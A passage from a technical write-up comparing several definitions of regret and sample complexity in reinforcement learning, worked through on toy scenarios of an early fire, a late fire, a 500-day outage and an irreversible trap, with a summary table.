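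With a moving reference, the trap has a regret of only 1 under average reward and under Liu and Su's definition, because the reference is zero once the agent can no longer earn anything after day 0. The outage has a higher regret than the trap under both, because the prospect of reopening keeps the reference above zero. Under Liu and Su's definition, the reference is γ^d when the business will reopen in d days, so the agent accumulates regret while it waits, even though no other action would be better.

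The definition in He et al. makes the late fire about 100 times as bad as the early one. If the agent's behaviour makes the late fire certain, its expected value is already lower on the days before the fire, whereas the early fire has no earlier days to affect. The expected value is lower by 1,000 on the day of the late fire, 990 the day before, 980 the day before that, and so on back to day 0. The sample complexity counts the 688 days on which this gap is above 1.

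| Definition | Early fire | Late fire | 500-day outage | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward, from the start (Wang and Si) | 1 − (−999) = 1,000 | 1 − (−999) = 1,000 | 500 × 1 = 500 | 10,000 × 1 = 10,000 |
| Average reward, from visited states | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 × 1 = 500 | 1 + 0 + 0 + … = 1 |
| γ-regret (Liu and Su) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 + γ^499 + … + γ = 99.3 | 1 + 0 + 0 + … = 1 |
| Sum of gaps (He and colleagues) | 1,000 | 1,000 × (1 − γ^1,001)/(1−γ) = 99,996 | (1 − γ^500)/(1−γ) = 99.3 | 1/(1−γ) = 100 |
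| Sample complexity: days with a gap above 1 | 1 | 688 | 1 | 1 |
| Asymptotic optimality, strong or weak | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Action-based + state-based (Plaut and colleagues), with a mentor who avoids the mistake | 1,000 + 0 | 1,000 + 0 | 1 + 499 = 500 | 1 + 9,999 = 10,000 |
| Normalised, from the start (Kosoy), γ = 0.99 | 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 | 0.01 × 1,000 × γ^1,000 = 0.0004 | 1 − γ^500 = 0.993 | 0.01 × 100 = 1 |
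| The same as γ approaches 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
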